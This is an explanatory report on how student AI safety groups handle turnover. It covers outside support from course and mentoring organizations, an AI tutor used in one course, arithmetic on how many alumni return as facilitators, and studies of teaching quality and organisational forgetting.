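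The guide gives reasons for some of these habits, which handover files often leave out. Chris used to let people who hadn't prepared listen silently, but they still disrupted the session and often came unprepared again, so Chris now asks them to reschedule. A first-time facilitator could take a term to discover this.

Some of the guide's advice doesn't work on campus, though. A group with one cohort has no other session to offer someone who hasn't done the reading. UBC's group avoided this problem by having everyone read during the meeting. Much of the guide's other advice, on microphones, cameras and breakout rooms, applies only to video calls.

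### Giving part of the job to an AI tutor

At least one course in 2026 uses an AI tutor for some of a facilitator's work. At Lens Academy, a nonprofit that teaches people about the risks of superintelligent AI, participants study on its website during the week. The tutor prompts them to explain ideas in their own words, answers their questions and helps them improve their answers. Software also schedules groups, sends calendar invitations and tracks attendance, which organizers usually do. A person, whom Lens Academy calls a navigator, still leads a weekly discussion.

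The first trial had 20 students and lasted seven weeks. Lens Academy doesn't appear to have published any measurements of what they learned, or a comparison with a course that had no tutor. The available evidence is praise from participants. *Reflections on Lens Academy* is a participant's account of a later six-week course. The participant used the tutor for definitions, explanations of difficult passages and feedback on written answers, and liked being able to ask questions without leaving the page. Another participant, commenting on Lens Academy's *If Everyone Reads It, Nobody Dies*, thought talking to the tutor was good preparation for the weekly discussion.

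People who enjoyed a course are more likely to write about it, so these accounts are weak evidence of how well the tutor works for most participants. *Research on AI Tutoring*, from Stanford's National Student Support Accelerator, concludes that there isn't yet enough evidence that AI tools that teach students directly are effective. It advises schools to prioritize tools that support human tutors.

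The tutor hasn't removed the need for facilitators. In August 2026, Lens Academy was still asking for volunteer navigators in *Announcing Forecasting, Modeling, and Shaping AI Futures*. If participants settle their simpler questions with a tutor during the week, they will probably bring harder ones to the meeting. A facilitator who has only just taken the course could find such a meeting more difficult.

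### Former organizers as mentors

Written materials can't answer a new leader's questions about their own plans. Kairos's Pathfinder program pairs organizers with people who have already run a group. Mentoring also keeps some of a departed leader's experience in use, because graduates who have moved away can still advise new organizers at other universities.

The most recent published mentor terms that include pay are from July 2025, in Kairos' *Apply as a Mentor*. Kairos sought mentors who had typically organized a university group for at least a year. They had to hold three weekly hour-long calls with their mentee, then meet monthly or bimonthly for the rest of the semester, and check in with Kairos for half an hour about once a month. Kairos paid $100 for the first three calls and $300 for continuing through the semester. Its *Apply to be a mentor for Pathfinder (Fall '26)!* (2026) again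 offered a semester-long role, with applications due by July 28, but the form's opening page doesn't mention pay, so the rates may have changed.

A mentor who met their mentee once a month for three months after the initial calls would spend about six hours talking to them. Somebody with a full-time job can manage that, and many mentors have worked at organizations such as METR and MATS, according to the Pathfinder Fellowship. So when an AI safety organization hires a group's best organizer, other groups may still benefit from what that person learned. But Antonio recommends that a leader and their successor meet weekly for several months, which would take much more than six hours.

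Pathfinder also offers workshops, including one on facilitating in-person courses, and a library with dozens of articles on running a group. Kairos adapted some of these articles from ones by Nikola Jurković of Harvard's group. This is probably the best example of one group's knowledge reaching organizers who never met Jurković.

Outside organizations can handle some of the financial work too. When Pathfinder began, Kairos offered each group $500 initially and more once its organizers had drafted a budget with their mentor. Groups without a legal entity get the money through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that acts as their fiscal sponsor. Organizers pay with a card that has a spending limit, so a leader who graduates doesn't have the group's money in their own bank account.

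A group can get more from this support by enrolling more than one person. Kairos generally recommends that all of a group's main organizers apply, each with their own form. A likely successor who takes part before the current leader leaves will already know a mentor when they take over. If only the leader applies, the group's connection to the mentor may end when the leader graduates.

Pathfinder has grown quickly, from 15 organizers a semester to over 100. Giving each of 100 organizers their own mentor would cost about $40,000 a semester at 2025 rates, a small amount compared with the $50 million Kairos has raised for two years of work on all its programs. Finding enough experienced organizers to serve as mentors is probably harder than paying them.

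The evidence that mentoring helps comes mostly from the people who received it. In testimonials Kairos chose for its website, an organizer at Durham University valued getting feedback on new programs from the first idea through to evaluation. Another, at Brazil's Fundação Getulio Vargas, believed their group wouldn't exist without Kairos's program.

Kairos has also identified around 80 people who took full-time AI safety jobs after its programs, but that total includes people from its research program as well as from the groups it supports. It doesn't appear to have published how many of those groups survive a change of leader, which would better show whether outside support helps with turnover.

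### What only the campus can supply

Even a group that uses everything on offer has to do some things itself.

| What a new leader needs | Who can provide it from outside | What the group must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Readings and session plans | BlueDot Impact | Fit them to its students and meeting times |
| Facilitation training | BlueDot Impact, as written materials | Find people to practice with |
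| Advice on running programs | Kairos, through mentors and articles | Find out what is different at its university |
| Money for food and events | Kairos, through BERI | Draft a budget and do the buying |
| Rooms, mailing lists and faculty contacts | Nobody, in most places | Keep its own records and relationships |

A mentor at another university can recommend department newsletters but usually won't know who sends them, or that a promising second-year student is about to spend a term abroad. The Christchurch organizer couldn't use BlueDot's materials to recruit participants and relied mostly on a local student society for that.

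Even with mentors and Kairos's support, the students restarting Penn's group had to track down the old group's accounts. An outside organization could have stored a list of those accounts, but somebody at Penn would have had to write it before leaving.

Kairos has plans that could narrow this gap. It wants to fund regional organizers who each serve several groups, and to set up residences where organizers can learn from other groups and help them. A regional organizer who stayed for five years could get to know staff at several universities and introduce each new leader to them. Regional organizers would suit a city with several campuses better than an isolated university.

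### Support organizations change too

The main objection to relying on outsiders is that they also change, sometimes as quickly as student groups do. By the early 2023 round, BlueDot Impact, which had spun out of the effective altruism group in Cambridge, had taken over the Cambridge course that many groups copied, according to its *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*. BlueDot later added courses on governance and biosecurity. After concluding from OpenAI's o3 model that AI progress had sped up, it interviewed more than 50 experts and planned a new set of courses to launch from late 2025. By 2026, BlueDot had no course under the original name for former students to come back and facilitate.

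Most of this change is probably good for groups. A course on AI goes out of date quickly, and few student groups could interview 50 experts before revising theirs. But a group's session plans for the old readings may not match the new ones. BlueDot allows copying, so organizers can save the version they taught, with their notes, and decide each summer whether to switch.

Responsibility for mentoring has also moved between organizations. By December 2023, CEA had spent two semesters trying out mentoring for AI safety organizers and planned to turn the work into an independent organization within about six months. That organization became Kairos, which ran the Fieldbuilder Support Program (FSP) and says it supported organizers at over 35 universities. Pathfinder replaced the FSP in July 2025. A student who entered university in autumn 2023 could have seen three mentoring programs by the start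 of their third year.

Pathfinder also replaced Open Philanthropy's funding for AI safety group organizers. Open Philanthropy said it preferred to move small grants elsewhere. It also said organizers had benefited from more active support, which it thought Kairos could provide better. It still considered student groups extremely valuable. Kairos promised to fund groups at similar levels, so most groups probably lost little money.

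The timing was harder on them because Covarrubias and Topaz announced the Pathfinder Fellowship on July 22 and applications closed on August 6, when many groups were dormant. Kairos accepted applications year-round for funding without mentoring, but warned that newcomers would probably have to complete Pathfinder first. A later round accepted applications until November 23, so groups that missed the summer deadline had another chance.

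Groups that rely on Kairos still depend indirectly on the same funder, because the $50 million came from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The money is meant to last two years, so a first-year who joined a group in autumn 2026 will probably still be an undergraduate when it runs out. Kairos also grew from three people to 12 during 2026, so at least nine of them had been there for less than a year. One commenter on its announcement worried that it was starting too many projects at once.

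Students can prepare for another change of provider without writing everything themselves, by keeping copies of what they use and learning who else could supply it. If a mentoring program closes, a group loses some advice for a term, but a group with no course materials may have to cancel its fellowship.

### Founding a new group instead

Some people who support campus groups work on starting new ones at universities that have none. This suggests that, instead of relying on succession, supporters could accept that some groups will lapse and get better at replacing them. In July 2026, *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (Chin and Rodskog, 2026) announced the Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds. Both of its leaders have founded campus groups. They believe many universities already have students who could start one but are put off by the work, don't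 know about the support available, or have never considered it.

The AI Safety Seeding Initiative looks for these students on social media and in online AI safety communities, and asks people to refer anyone who might be suitable, even if the chance is small. The team then holds a short call, which requires no preparation, to judge whether the candidate cares about the mission, knows enough about AI safety, shows initiative and has time. It helps promising students find co-founders, build a website, plan their first programs and apply to Pathfinder.

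The initiative may also continue to help particularly promising groups through the autumn. Besides giving advice, it is considering lending them organizers, from its own team or volunteers from other groups, to take over some of the work. This could be very useful to a founder working alone. But if people from elsewhere do the organizing, fewer local students learn how, and the volunteers have less time for their own groups.

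The initiative doesn't appear to have published any results from autumn 2026. Two students at Penn, one of the 36 universities on its priority list, announced their restart about a month after the list came out. This gives some support to the initiative's view that founders exist, though it doesn't show that the initiative recruited them.

A student was starting a group at the University of Southern California in 2022, but the university was on the list in 2026. If the list is accurate, that group either never got going or didn't last. Penn's earlier group had lapsed too. Finding a founder therefore only postpones the problem of succession, and sometimes not for long. A third-year who founds a group in September has four terms before graduating. By Antonio's rule, they should start looking for a successor between the end of their first term and the following June. The initiative doesn't mention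 a candidate's remaining years among the qualities it screens for, although it may ask about them when it discusses availability.

*The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* gives no figures for its claim that succession is much easier than revival, but a successor does have many resources that a founder lacks, such as alumni who might facilitate, a mailing list and people who can explain what went wrong last year. A founder can choose a plan more freely and may be more motivated than someone who took over reluctantly. The comparison doesn't matter for universities with no group, because there is nothing to inherit.

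Outside help matters most when a leader is about to graduate and nobody wants the job. The initiative's methods, a search for capable students and a short call, could find a successor as well as a founder. This would work better before the old leader leaves, while they can still introduce the new one to the members and hand over the passwords.

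## Do enough alumni come back to replace the facilitators who leave?

A group can borrow its course and its mentors, but it still needs someone to lead each cohort. If it relies on its own alumni, enough of them have to volunteer every year to replace the facilitators who graduate or stop. The number needed is easy to calculate, but it is much harder to find out how many alumni volunteer, because almost no group has published a count.

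### The replacement ratio

Suppose that every cohort has one facilitator. Let s be the share of this year's facilitators who will lead again next year, p the number of participants in each cohort, and c the conversion rate, meaning the share of participants who later facilitate. For every facilitator it has now, the group will have this many next year:

R = s + p × c

R is the replacement ratio, s covers the facilitators who stay, and p × c covers the alumni who join them. If R is at least 1, the program can keep its size. If R is lower, the group has to run fewer cohorts, recruit from outside, or ask some facilitators to lead more than one cohort.

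UBC appears to be the only campus group that has published enough data to calculate p × c. According to Lucy and Josh, one of the 32 people in its four autumn groups wanted to facilitate the next term, so p × c = 8 × 1/32 = 0.25. To run four groups again, UBC would have needed s to be at least 0.75. If each group had one facilitator, three of the four facilitators would have had to return.

The actual shortage was smaller because UBC ran only two groups in the second term. One new volunteer and one returning facilitator could have led them, though the founders don't say how many returned. Because spring courses are usually smaller, a campus group can get through spring with few facilitators and not notice the shortage until September, when applications rise again and that year's graduates have left.

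One volunteer is also very little evidence, since one more would have doubled UBC's conversion rate. If we treat the 32 as a random sample of the people UBC might teach, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 0.1% to 16%. At 16%, alumni could replace every facilitator even if none stayed, but at 0.1% they would replace almost nobody.

The rate might also rise over time. Josh suggests that people often need months or years to absorb the arguments about AI risk, so someone who wasn't interested in facilitating in January might be by autumn.

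### A full year

Most groups lose people mainly over the summer, so a yearly calculation is more useful. In a hypothetical group, 25% of facilitators graduate each year and 30% of the rest stop for other reasons. Then s = 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525, and the group needs 0.475 new facilitators for each current one. With seven participants per cohort, c must be at least 0.475 ÷ 7, or about 6.8%.

That is more than twice UBC's rate. At UBC's rate, R would be about 0.74, so a program with eight facilitators would have six a year later and four or five the year after.

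At these departure rates, a facilitator serves 2.1 years on average and teaches about 15 people. The 6.8% means the program keeps its size if one of those 15 becomes a facilitator.

The departure rates are guesses, but they aren't extreme. At George Washington University, three of roughly six organizers left after one semester, according to *Reflections on building an AI policy student group*. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative has 50 to 100 active members, and more than 15 members got paid fellowships or full-time roles in about a year. Some of them may have stayed involved or come back after a summer away, and the group doesn't say how many were facilitators.

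The table shows how the required conversion rate changes if one assumption in the example changes.

| Change to the example | Conversion rate needed |
|---|---|
| None | 6.8% |
| Five participants in each cohort | 9.5% |
| Half of the facilitators graduate each year | 9.3% |
| No facilitator stays for a second year | 14.3% |
| Two facilitators share each cohort | 13.6% |
| Each facilitator leads two cohorts a year | 3.4% |
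| The group wants 20% more facilitators next year | 9.6% |
| Alumni must assist for a year before they lead | 12.9% |

Having each facilitator lead two cohorts a year helps most, because each then teaches twice as many possible successors. Some groups already do something similar. *College students, you should run a virtual summer EA intro* reports that Princeton's effective altruism group had 10 facilitators running 14 cohorts in summer 2026, with over 130 sign-ups. The extra work might make more people quit, but even if half of the non-graduating facilitators stopped each year, instead of 30%, the group would need a conversion rate of only 4.5%.

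Sharing cohorts has the opposite effect, because a group that always uses pairs needs twice as many facilitators. It makes more sense to use pairs only for a newcomer's first term. The training should be short, because over a full year nearly half of the trainees would graduate or lose interest before leading anything (last row of the table).

Small groups can also lose facilitators by chance. If each person decides independently, a program with four facilitators that meets the 6.8% target on average still has about a 40% chance of having fewer than four the next year. To have a 90% chance of at least four, it would need a conversion rate of around 14%, twice the break-even rate.

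### How many people are left to ask

The conversion rate is a share of everyone who starts the course, but someone who drops out in week three is unlikely to lead it the next year. Suppose technical and policy cohorts both start with seven people and shrink as Georgia Tech's did in 2025–26, the technical cohorts to about 50% of their starting size and the policy cohorts to about 85%. A group that needed 6.8% of starters to return would have to recruit about one in seven of those who finished the technical course, but only one in 12 or 13 of those who finished the policy course.

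Following Georgia Tech's advice on cohort sizes removes most of this difference. A technical cohort that starts with 11 people ends with five or six, and a policy cohort that starts with seven ends with six. In both cases, the group needs about one in 12 of the people who finish to come back as facilitators. So heavy dropout doesn't have to cause a shortage of facilitators if the group can start with larger cohorts.

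Some alumni may not be able to lead a cohort on campus. Of the 169 or so people Georgia Tech's group accepted in 2025–26, 75 took the course online and 27 weren't students. Online alumni who live far from Atlanta can't lead the in-person cohorts that the group now prefers. Alumni who aren't students might still be useful if they live nearby, though, since they won't graduate and leave.

AIS Collab Germany, which runs AI safety discussion groups for students and professionals, has published figures for two rounds. It isn't a campus group, but its figures show how much the number of facilitators matters. The last two columns use the invented example's assumed return rate of 52.5% for moderators (AIS Collab's word for facilitators).

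| Round | Attended at least once | Finished | Moderators | New moderators needed | Share of finishers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023 | 63 | 30 | 16 | 7.6 | 25% |
| Summer 2024 | 60 | 38 | 9 | 4.3 | 11% |

The two rounds had almost the same number of participants, but the second had fewer moderators and more finishers, so it would have needed less than half as large a share of its finishers to replace its moderators. The program doesn't report how many first-round moderators returned or how many of the nine in the second round had taken the course, so the fall from 16 moderators to nine can't be read as a replacement ratio of 0.56. The program may have needed fewer moderators because it ran only nine groups in the second round, down from roughly 12–14.

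The program then grew much faster than its alumni could have supported. In spring 2025 it took participants from many countries and assigned 236 people to groups. It would have needed about 35 moderators to keep the previous round's ratio of participants to moderators. Even if all nine moderators from that round had returned, 26 of the 38 people who finished in summer 2024 would have had to join them, so a program that quadruples in size has to find most of its facilitators elsewhere.

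### Two percentages from Georgia Tech

More than 90% of Georgia Tech's organizers and engaged members had taken the fellowship, but Yixiong and Parv also estimate that fewer than 20% of fellows became engaged members. The fellowship looks like an excellent source of new people by the first figure and a poor one by the second.

Both figures can be true because they are shares of different groups. Suppose 112 people take the fellowship, in 16 cohorts of seven, and 20 of them (18%) become engaged members. If the group has two other engaged members who never took the fellowship, 20 of its 22 engaged members (91%) are former fellows. Yixiong and Parv call this "high recall and low precision" because the fellowship includes nearly everyone who will become engaged, along with many people who won't.

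A group can also raise the first figure without keeping any more of its fellows. *AI safety university organizing* reports that organizers from 13 groups agreed that finishing an introductory course is often a good minimum requirement for membership. If a group applies that rule strictly, all its members are alumni, even if only three out of 100 fellows stay. Georgia Tech's group doesn't appear to have such a rule, but recruiting organizers from its fellowship graduates also raises the figure.

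Only the second figure helps estimate the replacement ratio, and it gives an upper limit. If fewer than 20% of fellows become engaged, a group that needs 6.8% of all fellows to facilitate has to persuade more than a third of its engaged alumni to lead a cohort. Some will prefer to do research, and others will be busy running the group.

### Figures from other groups

Other groups have counted people who stayed involved, but not how many facilitated. In *Why student groups should run summer fellowships*, an organizer describes an effective altruism fellowship that Yale's group ran in summer 2021. Fifteen people began, 12 finished and six stayed involved. The spring fellowship had 17 graduates, but only four stayed involved.

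| Group and period | People counted | Outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBC, autumn 2024 | 32 accepted | 1 wanted to facilitate the next term | 3% |
| Georgia Tech, 2024–25 | 96–128 fellows | Became engaged members | Under 20% |
| Georgia Tech self-study groups | About 40 participants | 2 still work with the group | 5% |
| Yale effective altruism, spring 2021 | 17 who finished | 4 remained involved | 24% |
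| Yale effective altruism, summer 2021 | 12 who finished | 6 remained involved | 50% |
| George Washington, spring 2026 | About 50 who came at least once | About 12 came regularly | 24% |

UBC's share is the only one that counts people who wanted to facilitate. It is also the lowest, as expected, since leading a cohort takes more commitment than coming to meetings. The other shares only set an upper limit on a group's conversion rate. For example, Yale's rate would have been 20% of those who started if three of its six summer fellows had gone on to facilitate, and zero if none had.

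Five of those six were first-years. A group that recruits mainly first-years can keep a larger share of its facilitators each year and so needs fewer new ones. The summer course may have done better because of its students, timing or teaching, but with so few people, the difference could also be chance.

*I made an AI safety fellowship. What I wish I knew* doesn't say where the new co-facilitator came from. If they took the Christchurch course, roughly one in nine regular participants came back to lead, which is well above the 6.8% in the example. But more than nine people may have started the course, so the rate among everyone who started could be lower.

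Northwestern's group couldn't accept more people because it lacked experienced facilitators. It gives no counts of returning alumni or departing facilitators. On its *Spring 2025 AI Safety Fellowship* page, it invites anyone comfortable with the syllabus to get in touch about facilitating, whether or not they have taken the course.

The limit on admissions is good evidence of a shortage but not of a low replacement ratio. The group might have replaced everyone who left and still been short because more people were applying. Or it might have had willing alumni whom it didn't consider experienced enough. In that case, it would need to train them, and recruiting more volunteers wouldn't help much.

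### Does facilitating keep people involved?

Some organizers hope that leading a cohort will keep alumni in the group. If it does, a group could improve its replacement ratio by giving cohorts to alumni who would otherwise leave. But the alumni who agree to facilitate may be those who would have stayed anyway.

Suppose 100 people finish a course. Twenty of them are keen, and 80% of the keen ones are still involved a year later, compared with 5% of the other 80. Ten of the keen people lead cohorts, which has no effect on whether they stay. A year later, eight of the ten facilitators are still involved, but only 12 of the 90 other alumni are. Facilitators seem six times as likely to stay, although facilitating made no difference.

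Now suppose that all 100 were equally keen at the start, that 13% would normally stay, and that leading a cohort raises this to 80%. The group's records would look the same, but giving cohorts to ten more alumni would keep about seven extra people, whereas in the first case it would keep none. A group can calculate its replacement ratio without knowing which case is true, but it needs to know before it appoints facilitators in the hope of keeping them.

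Georgia Tech's group gives some reason to believe each explanation. Its organizers think that encouraging promising members to be more ambitious often becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy. But they choose whom to encourage partly for reliability and dedication, so those members were already more likely to stay.

They also report that almost everyone in the group who has completed a competitive fellowship, or is likely to work in AI safety for a long time, showed interest early. This suggests that commitment often comes before any role in the group. But they don't say how many people showed early interest and then left, so outsiders can't tell how well early interest predicts who will stay.

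A group's average survey rating can rise because people leave, even if nobody changes their mind. In UBC's survey of career intentions, the average rose from 3.41 out of 5 after the first session, when 22 people answered, to 3.69 after the last, when 16 did. If the six missing people had given an average rating of about 2.7 at the start, their absence could account for the whole increase. The founders couldn't check this because the answers were anonymous. A group that surveys only its remaining facilitators would have the same problem.

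The George Washington group's exit survey is even harder to interpret. Respondents rated their plans to stay involved the next semester at 4.3 out of 5 on average, but the question excluded students who were graduating or going abroad. The founder also notes that current members are a very biased sample, because people who tried the group and disliked it had already left.

Yale's effective altruism group had a more promising source of evidence, because it had scored applications before people joined. In *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, McCurdy and Thomas Woodside compared accepted applicants' scores with how engaged they later became, and found no correlation. They checked after noticing that a couple of people who had barely been accepted became extremely engaged.

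This could mean that the interviews measured commitment poorly, or that commitment develops during and after a course, which would be encouraging for groups that want to develop their own facilitators. Either way, comparing facilitators with other alumni who had similar application scores doesn't solve the selection problem, because people with the same score may have differed greatly in how likely they were to stay.

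Rejected applicants aren't a good comparison either. McCurdy and Woodside knew of only about three who later became involved in the group, all of whom had reapplied and completed the fellowship. They suspect the fellowship makes people more engaged, but also that rejection puts people off. Alumni who ask to lead a cohort and are turned down might lose interest for the same reason, which would make facilitating look better for retention than it is.

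Conversion rates are hard to compare between groups because a more selective group could have a higher rate simply by starting with keener people. The organizers from 13 groups recommended an application that takes at least 15 minutes because it screens out less motivated people. UBC accepted 55% of its autumn applicants, while the German program accepted 82 of 83 in summer 2024, and 22 of those accepted never came to a session.

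A lottery would give a much clearer answer. If 12 suitable alumni wanted to lead six cohorts, the group could choose six at random to lead now, offer the other six a cohort the following year, and count how many of each six were still involved just before that second round. One group would learn little from 12 people, though. Organizers would need about 190 volunteers to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in retention from 50% to 70%, so many groups would have to take part. A lottery also requires more volunteers than cohorts, and UBC had one volunteer for two cohorts.

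## Does facilitation get worse when experienced people leave?

Even if a group replaces every facilitator who leaves, beginners will lead more of its cohorts the next year. This could make the course worse in two ways. A new facilitator may lead discussions less well than the person they replaced. The group may also forget what its former facilitators had learned, such as which readings confuse people, and that would affect every cohort, even those led by experienced facilitators.

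No study appears to have measured the effects of inexperience or forgetting in campus AI safety groups, partly because the groups are so small. If 60% of participants finished the course with a facilitator who had led it before and 50% finished with a new one, researchers would need around 770 participants, split evenly between the two kinds of facilitator, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A program the size of Georgia Tech's in 2024–25 would take six to eight years to teach that many. Researchers would actually need even more participants, because people in the same cohort influence one another.

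Researchers have far more data on universities, schools, ambulance companies and factories. Their results are useful, but none of these places is much like a voluntary discussion group.

### Students and professors teaching the same course

The closest comparison comes from a Dutch business school that did most of its teaching in tutorials. Groups of up to 16 students met for two hours, twelve times in eight weeks, to discuss readings or exercises. The instructor might be a full professor or another student. *Students are Almost as Effective as Professors in University Teaching* (Feld, Salamanca and Zölitz, 2019) compared the two using about 42,000 course grades. The school assigned people to tutorial groups more or less at random, so professors didn't systematically get better students.

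Having a student instructor instead of a senior one (a postdoc, lecturer or professor) lowered grades by 1.7% of a standard deviation, or about 0.03 points on the Dutch ten-point scale. The 95% confidence interval excludes a loss of more than 3.7% of a standard deviation. Student instructors had no clear effect on how many people failed or dropped the course, or on grades in the next course in the same department.

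The average hides some differences between courses and between students.

| Who was taught | Effect of a student instructor on grades (% of a standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Everyone | −1.7 |
| First-year courses | −0.2 |
| Later courses | −2.8 |
| Mathematical courses | +1.7 |
| Non-mathematical courses | −3.0 |
| Students with above-median grades | +0.6 |
| Students with below-median grades | −3.8 |

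A fellowship is probably more like the non-mathematical courses, because a facilitator often can't settle an argument by checking the answer. But even in those courses, the difference is tiny.

*Are Professors Worth It?* (Feld, Salamanca and Zölitz, 2018), an earlier paper on the same school, helps explain why. It found that individual instructors hardly differed in how much they raised grades, whatever their rank. An instructor one standard deviation better than average raised grades by 2% of a standard deviation, compared with 5% to 12% in studies of university lecturers. Replacing the worst 5% of instructors with average ones would have raised the average grade by only 0.3% of a standard deviation.

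These instructors had little room to do well or badly, because a course coordinator chose the material and wrote the plan. The instructors guided the discussion and helped people who got stuck. A campus group can do something similar by giving every facilitator the same session plans. Who leads each cohort would then matter less, though a very good facilitator would have less freedom to depart from the plan.

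### Beginners and bad matches

The 2018 paper left out instructors who had taught a subject only once, because its method needed at least two rounds of data for each person. The 2019 paper included them and found that the student instructors among them lowered grades by about 10% of a standard deviation, or 0.19 points. They also raised the failure rate by 2.3 percentage points, and their students rated the course 37% of a standard deviation lower. They taught less than 10% of the sample, so they barely affected the average.

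Student instructors were no worse in their first term of teaching than in later ones. If anything, they got slightly worse with time, though that could be chance. The data therefore don't support blaming bad teaching on inexperience. It seems more likely that people who were bad at teaching didn't return, either because they disliked it or because the school noticed their ratings.

For a campus group, this suggests that an unsuitable facilitator is a bigger danger than a new one. The Dutch school could stop hiring someone after one bad term, but a group as short of volunteers as UBC's can't easily do that. Many campus facilitators lead only once because they graduate, so a group can't assume that those who didn't come back were bad at it.

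The results from busy terms are more encouraging. When the school needed many student instructors, it employed 32 on average, compared with 14 in quieter terms. Those it hired in busy terms had first-year grades about half a point lower, but their students did no worse. Feld and colleagues warn against applying this to a school that uses only student instructors, which would need about 74 a term and would have to put them in courses that don't suit them. They also found signs that a student instructor lowered the grades of students who had already had several, by as much as 10% of a standard deviation for those who had had seven or more, though this evidence is weak because few students had that many.

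These results may not apply directly to fellowships. Grades measure what someone learned from the set material, while a fellowship is supposed to make people think about AI risk and want to continue. Students rated courses 9.5% of a standard deviation lower when a student taught them, and found the material less stimulating by a similar amount. Attendance at the Dutch tutorials was compulsory, and students who missed too many could fail. Bored fellowship participants can stay at home, so a small difference in enjoyment could become a larger difference in attendance.

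The Dutch school also kept its course coordinators, solution manuals and lesson plans when an instructor left. Its results are therefore most useful for estimating what a group loses by using a beginner when everything else stays in place. They are of little use for estimating the loss when a group's only organizer graduates and takes the lesson plans.

### Can training replace experience?

If inexperience matters, training might make up for some of it. The organizers of the summer 2021 round of AGI Safety Fundamentals offered their 28 facilitators a one-hour workshop. Facilitators discussed good practice and took turns handling a difficult discussion in a role-play. But the workshop was optional, so those who attended may have been better facilitators to begin with.

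Saeri and Noetel describe a longer course in *What we learned from training EA community members in facilitation skills*. Both are academics with a lot of teaching experience, and they had helped BlueDot Impact revise its facilitator training in early 2023. They invited 11 people from effective altruism groups and organizations in Australia and New Zealand to two online workshops. Each workshop lasted two hours and had one to two hours of preparation, for a total of six to eight hours.

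Part of the course taught a routine for leading a discussion. The facilitator asks a question, pauses so people can think, picks someone to answer, listens, builds on what they said and then summarizes. The facilitator also keeps asking what the discussion is for at that moment, because the answer affects whom to pick and what to emphasize. Trainees practiced by leading the others through a task for about 15 minutes, then wrote down what had gone well or badly and heard from the rest of the group.

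Nine people filled in a survey before the course and seven afterwards. Average confidence rose by 0.5 on a five-point scale, with the largest gain in managing participants and the smallest in asking questions. The loss of two respondents probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because if the other seven hadn't changed at all, those two must have averaged 2.25 points below them in the first survey.

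Confidence is a poor measure of skill, though. One participant wrote that the course showed them how much they had to learn about something they had thought was easy. Someone like that could become less confident while becoming a better facilitator. Three months later, participants said they listened more actively, summarized more often and saw more people join in at their events. These answers are more useful than a confidence score, but they are still self-reported, and nobody asked the people who attended the events.

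Most of the trainees had facilitated before, so a first-time facilitator might gain more from the course or be less able to use it. Saeri and Noetel also doubt that the course would be easy to scale. Some participants thought the most valuable part was an atmosphere in which they could fail, hear criticism and try again, which depends heavily on who runs the training. A campus group can reuse a former leader's exercises, but it still needs someone who can make nervous students comfortable making mistakes.

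### When teachers leave a school

Most evidence that departures do harm beyond putting a beginner in charge comes from schools. In *How teacher turnover harms student achievement*, Ronfeldt, Loeb and Wyckoff (2013) compared students in the same grade at the same school in different years, using over 850,000 observations of fourth and fifth graders in New York City across eight years. Students did worse in both English and math when more of the grade's teachers had left, especially in schools with more low-performing and Black students.

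The University of Michigan's *Teacher turnover harms student learning* estimates that math scores are 8.2% to 10.2% of a standard deviation lower in a year when all of a grade's teachers are replaced than in a year when none are. Losing one teacher in four would therefore lower scores by about a quarter as much, which is still more than the average gap between student and professor instructors in the Dutch tutorials.

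Ronfeldt and colleagues also found signs that turnover was disruptive in itself, and not only because the new teachers were worse. Students did worse after turnover even when their own teacher had stayed. Perhaps those teachers spent time helping newcomers or no longer had colleagues who knew how the school worked, but the researchers couldn't tell which. A problem at the school that year, such as a conflict with the principal, might also have driven teachers out and harmed the teaching of those who remained.

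Facilitators depend on each other much less than teachers do. A teacher may plan lessons with the other teachers in their grade and deal with the same children every day, while two facilitators may see each other for half an hour a week. If facilitators run their cohorts separately using a shared plan, one of them can leave without much effect on the other cohorts. The school results are more relevant when the person who leaves also booked the rooms, answered questions and ran the facilitators' meeting, because the others have to take on that work.

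In an article for the Centre for Market and Public Organisation, the researchers suggest that schools should plan for turnover so that a departing teacher's knowledge stays in the school. Campus groups have even more reason to do this because they know a year ahead who will graduate.

### The forgetting equation

Some of what a group knows comes from small, informal adjustments. In 2022, the organizers at Harvard and MIT watched how the first cohorts to meet each week reacted to the readings, and tried to replace any that went badly with clearer ones before the later cohorts met. By December they knew a lot about which explanations worked for beginners, and they could take much of that knowledge with them when they left.

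Researchers who study this kind of loss often use a simple equation:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

K(t) is the know-how an organization has in year t, λ is the share of last year's know-how it keeps, and q(t) is what it adds through this year's experience. Nobody can observe know-how directly, so researchers count past work, such as ships built or emergencies attended, and choose the λ that best fits the organization's performance.

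If a group keeps half of its know-how each year (λ = 0.5), a quarter of what it knows today will be left after two years and an eighth after three. A first-year student takes about three years to become one of the oldest people in the group.

The equation also implies a limit on how much a group can know. If a group gains the same amount q every year, its know-how rises toward q ÷ (1 − λ), which is 2q when λ is 0.5. A new group would reach 1.75q in its third year, so a group that has run for ten years would know only slightly more than one that has run for three. If the group kept 80% of its know-how each year, rather than 50%, the limit would rise to 5q. To reach the same limit while still keeping 50%, it would have to gain two and a half times as much experience every year.

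Campus groups don't know their own λ, and estimates from other organizations vary widely. The blogger kingcnut quotes two estimates for wartime shipyards in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. In the earlier one, knowledge decayed by 15% to 25% a month, which would leave 3% to 14% after a year. Peter Thompson later allowed for other influences and estimated 3% to 6% a month, which would leave 48% to 69%. So 50% a year is a reasonable assumption for an example, but it is not an estimate for student groups.

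### Do departures cause the forgetting?

An organization can forget even when nobody leaves, because people get out of practice. Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, followed 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania for a year and a half. The stores made pizzas more cheaply as they gained experience, but what they had learned depreciated rapidly. Darr, Argote and Epple suggested high staff turnover as a possible reason. However, López and Suñé, in *Turnover-induced Forgetting*, point out that the pizza data didn't confirm this, and that a study of wartime shipbuilding also found no significant effect of hiring and firing on productivity.

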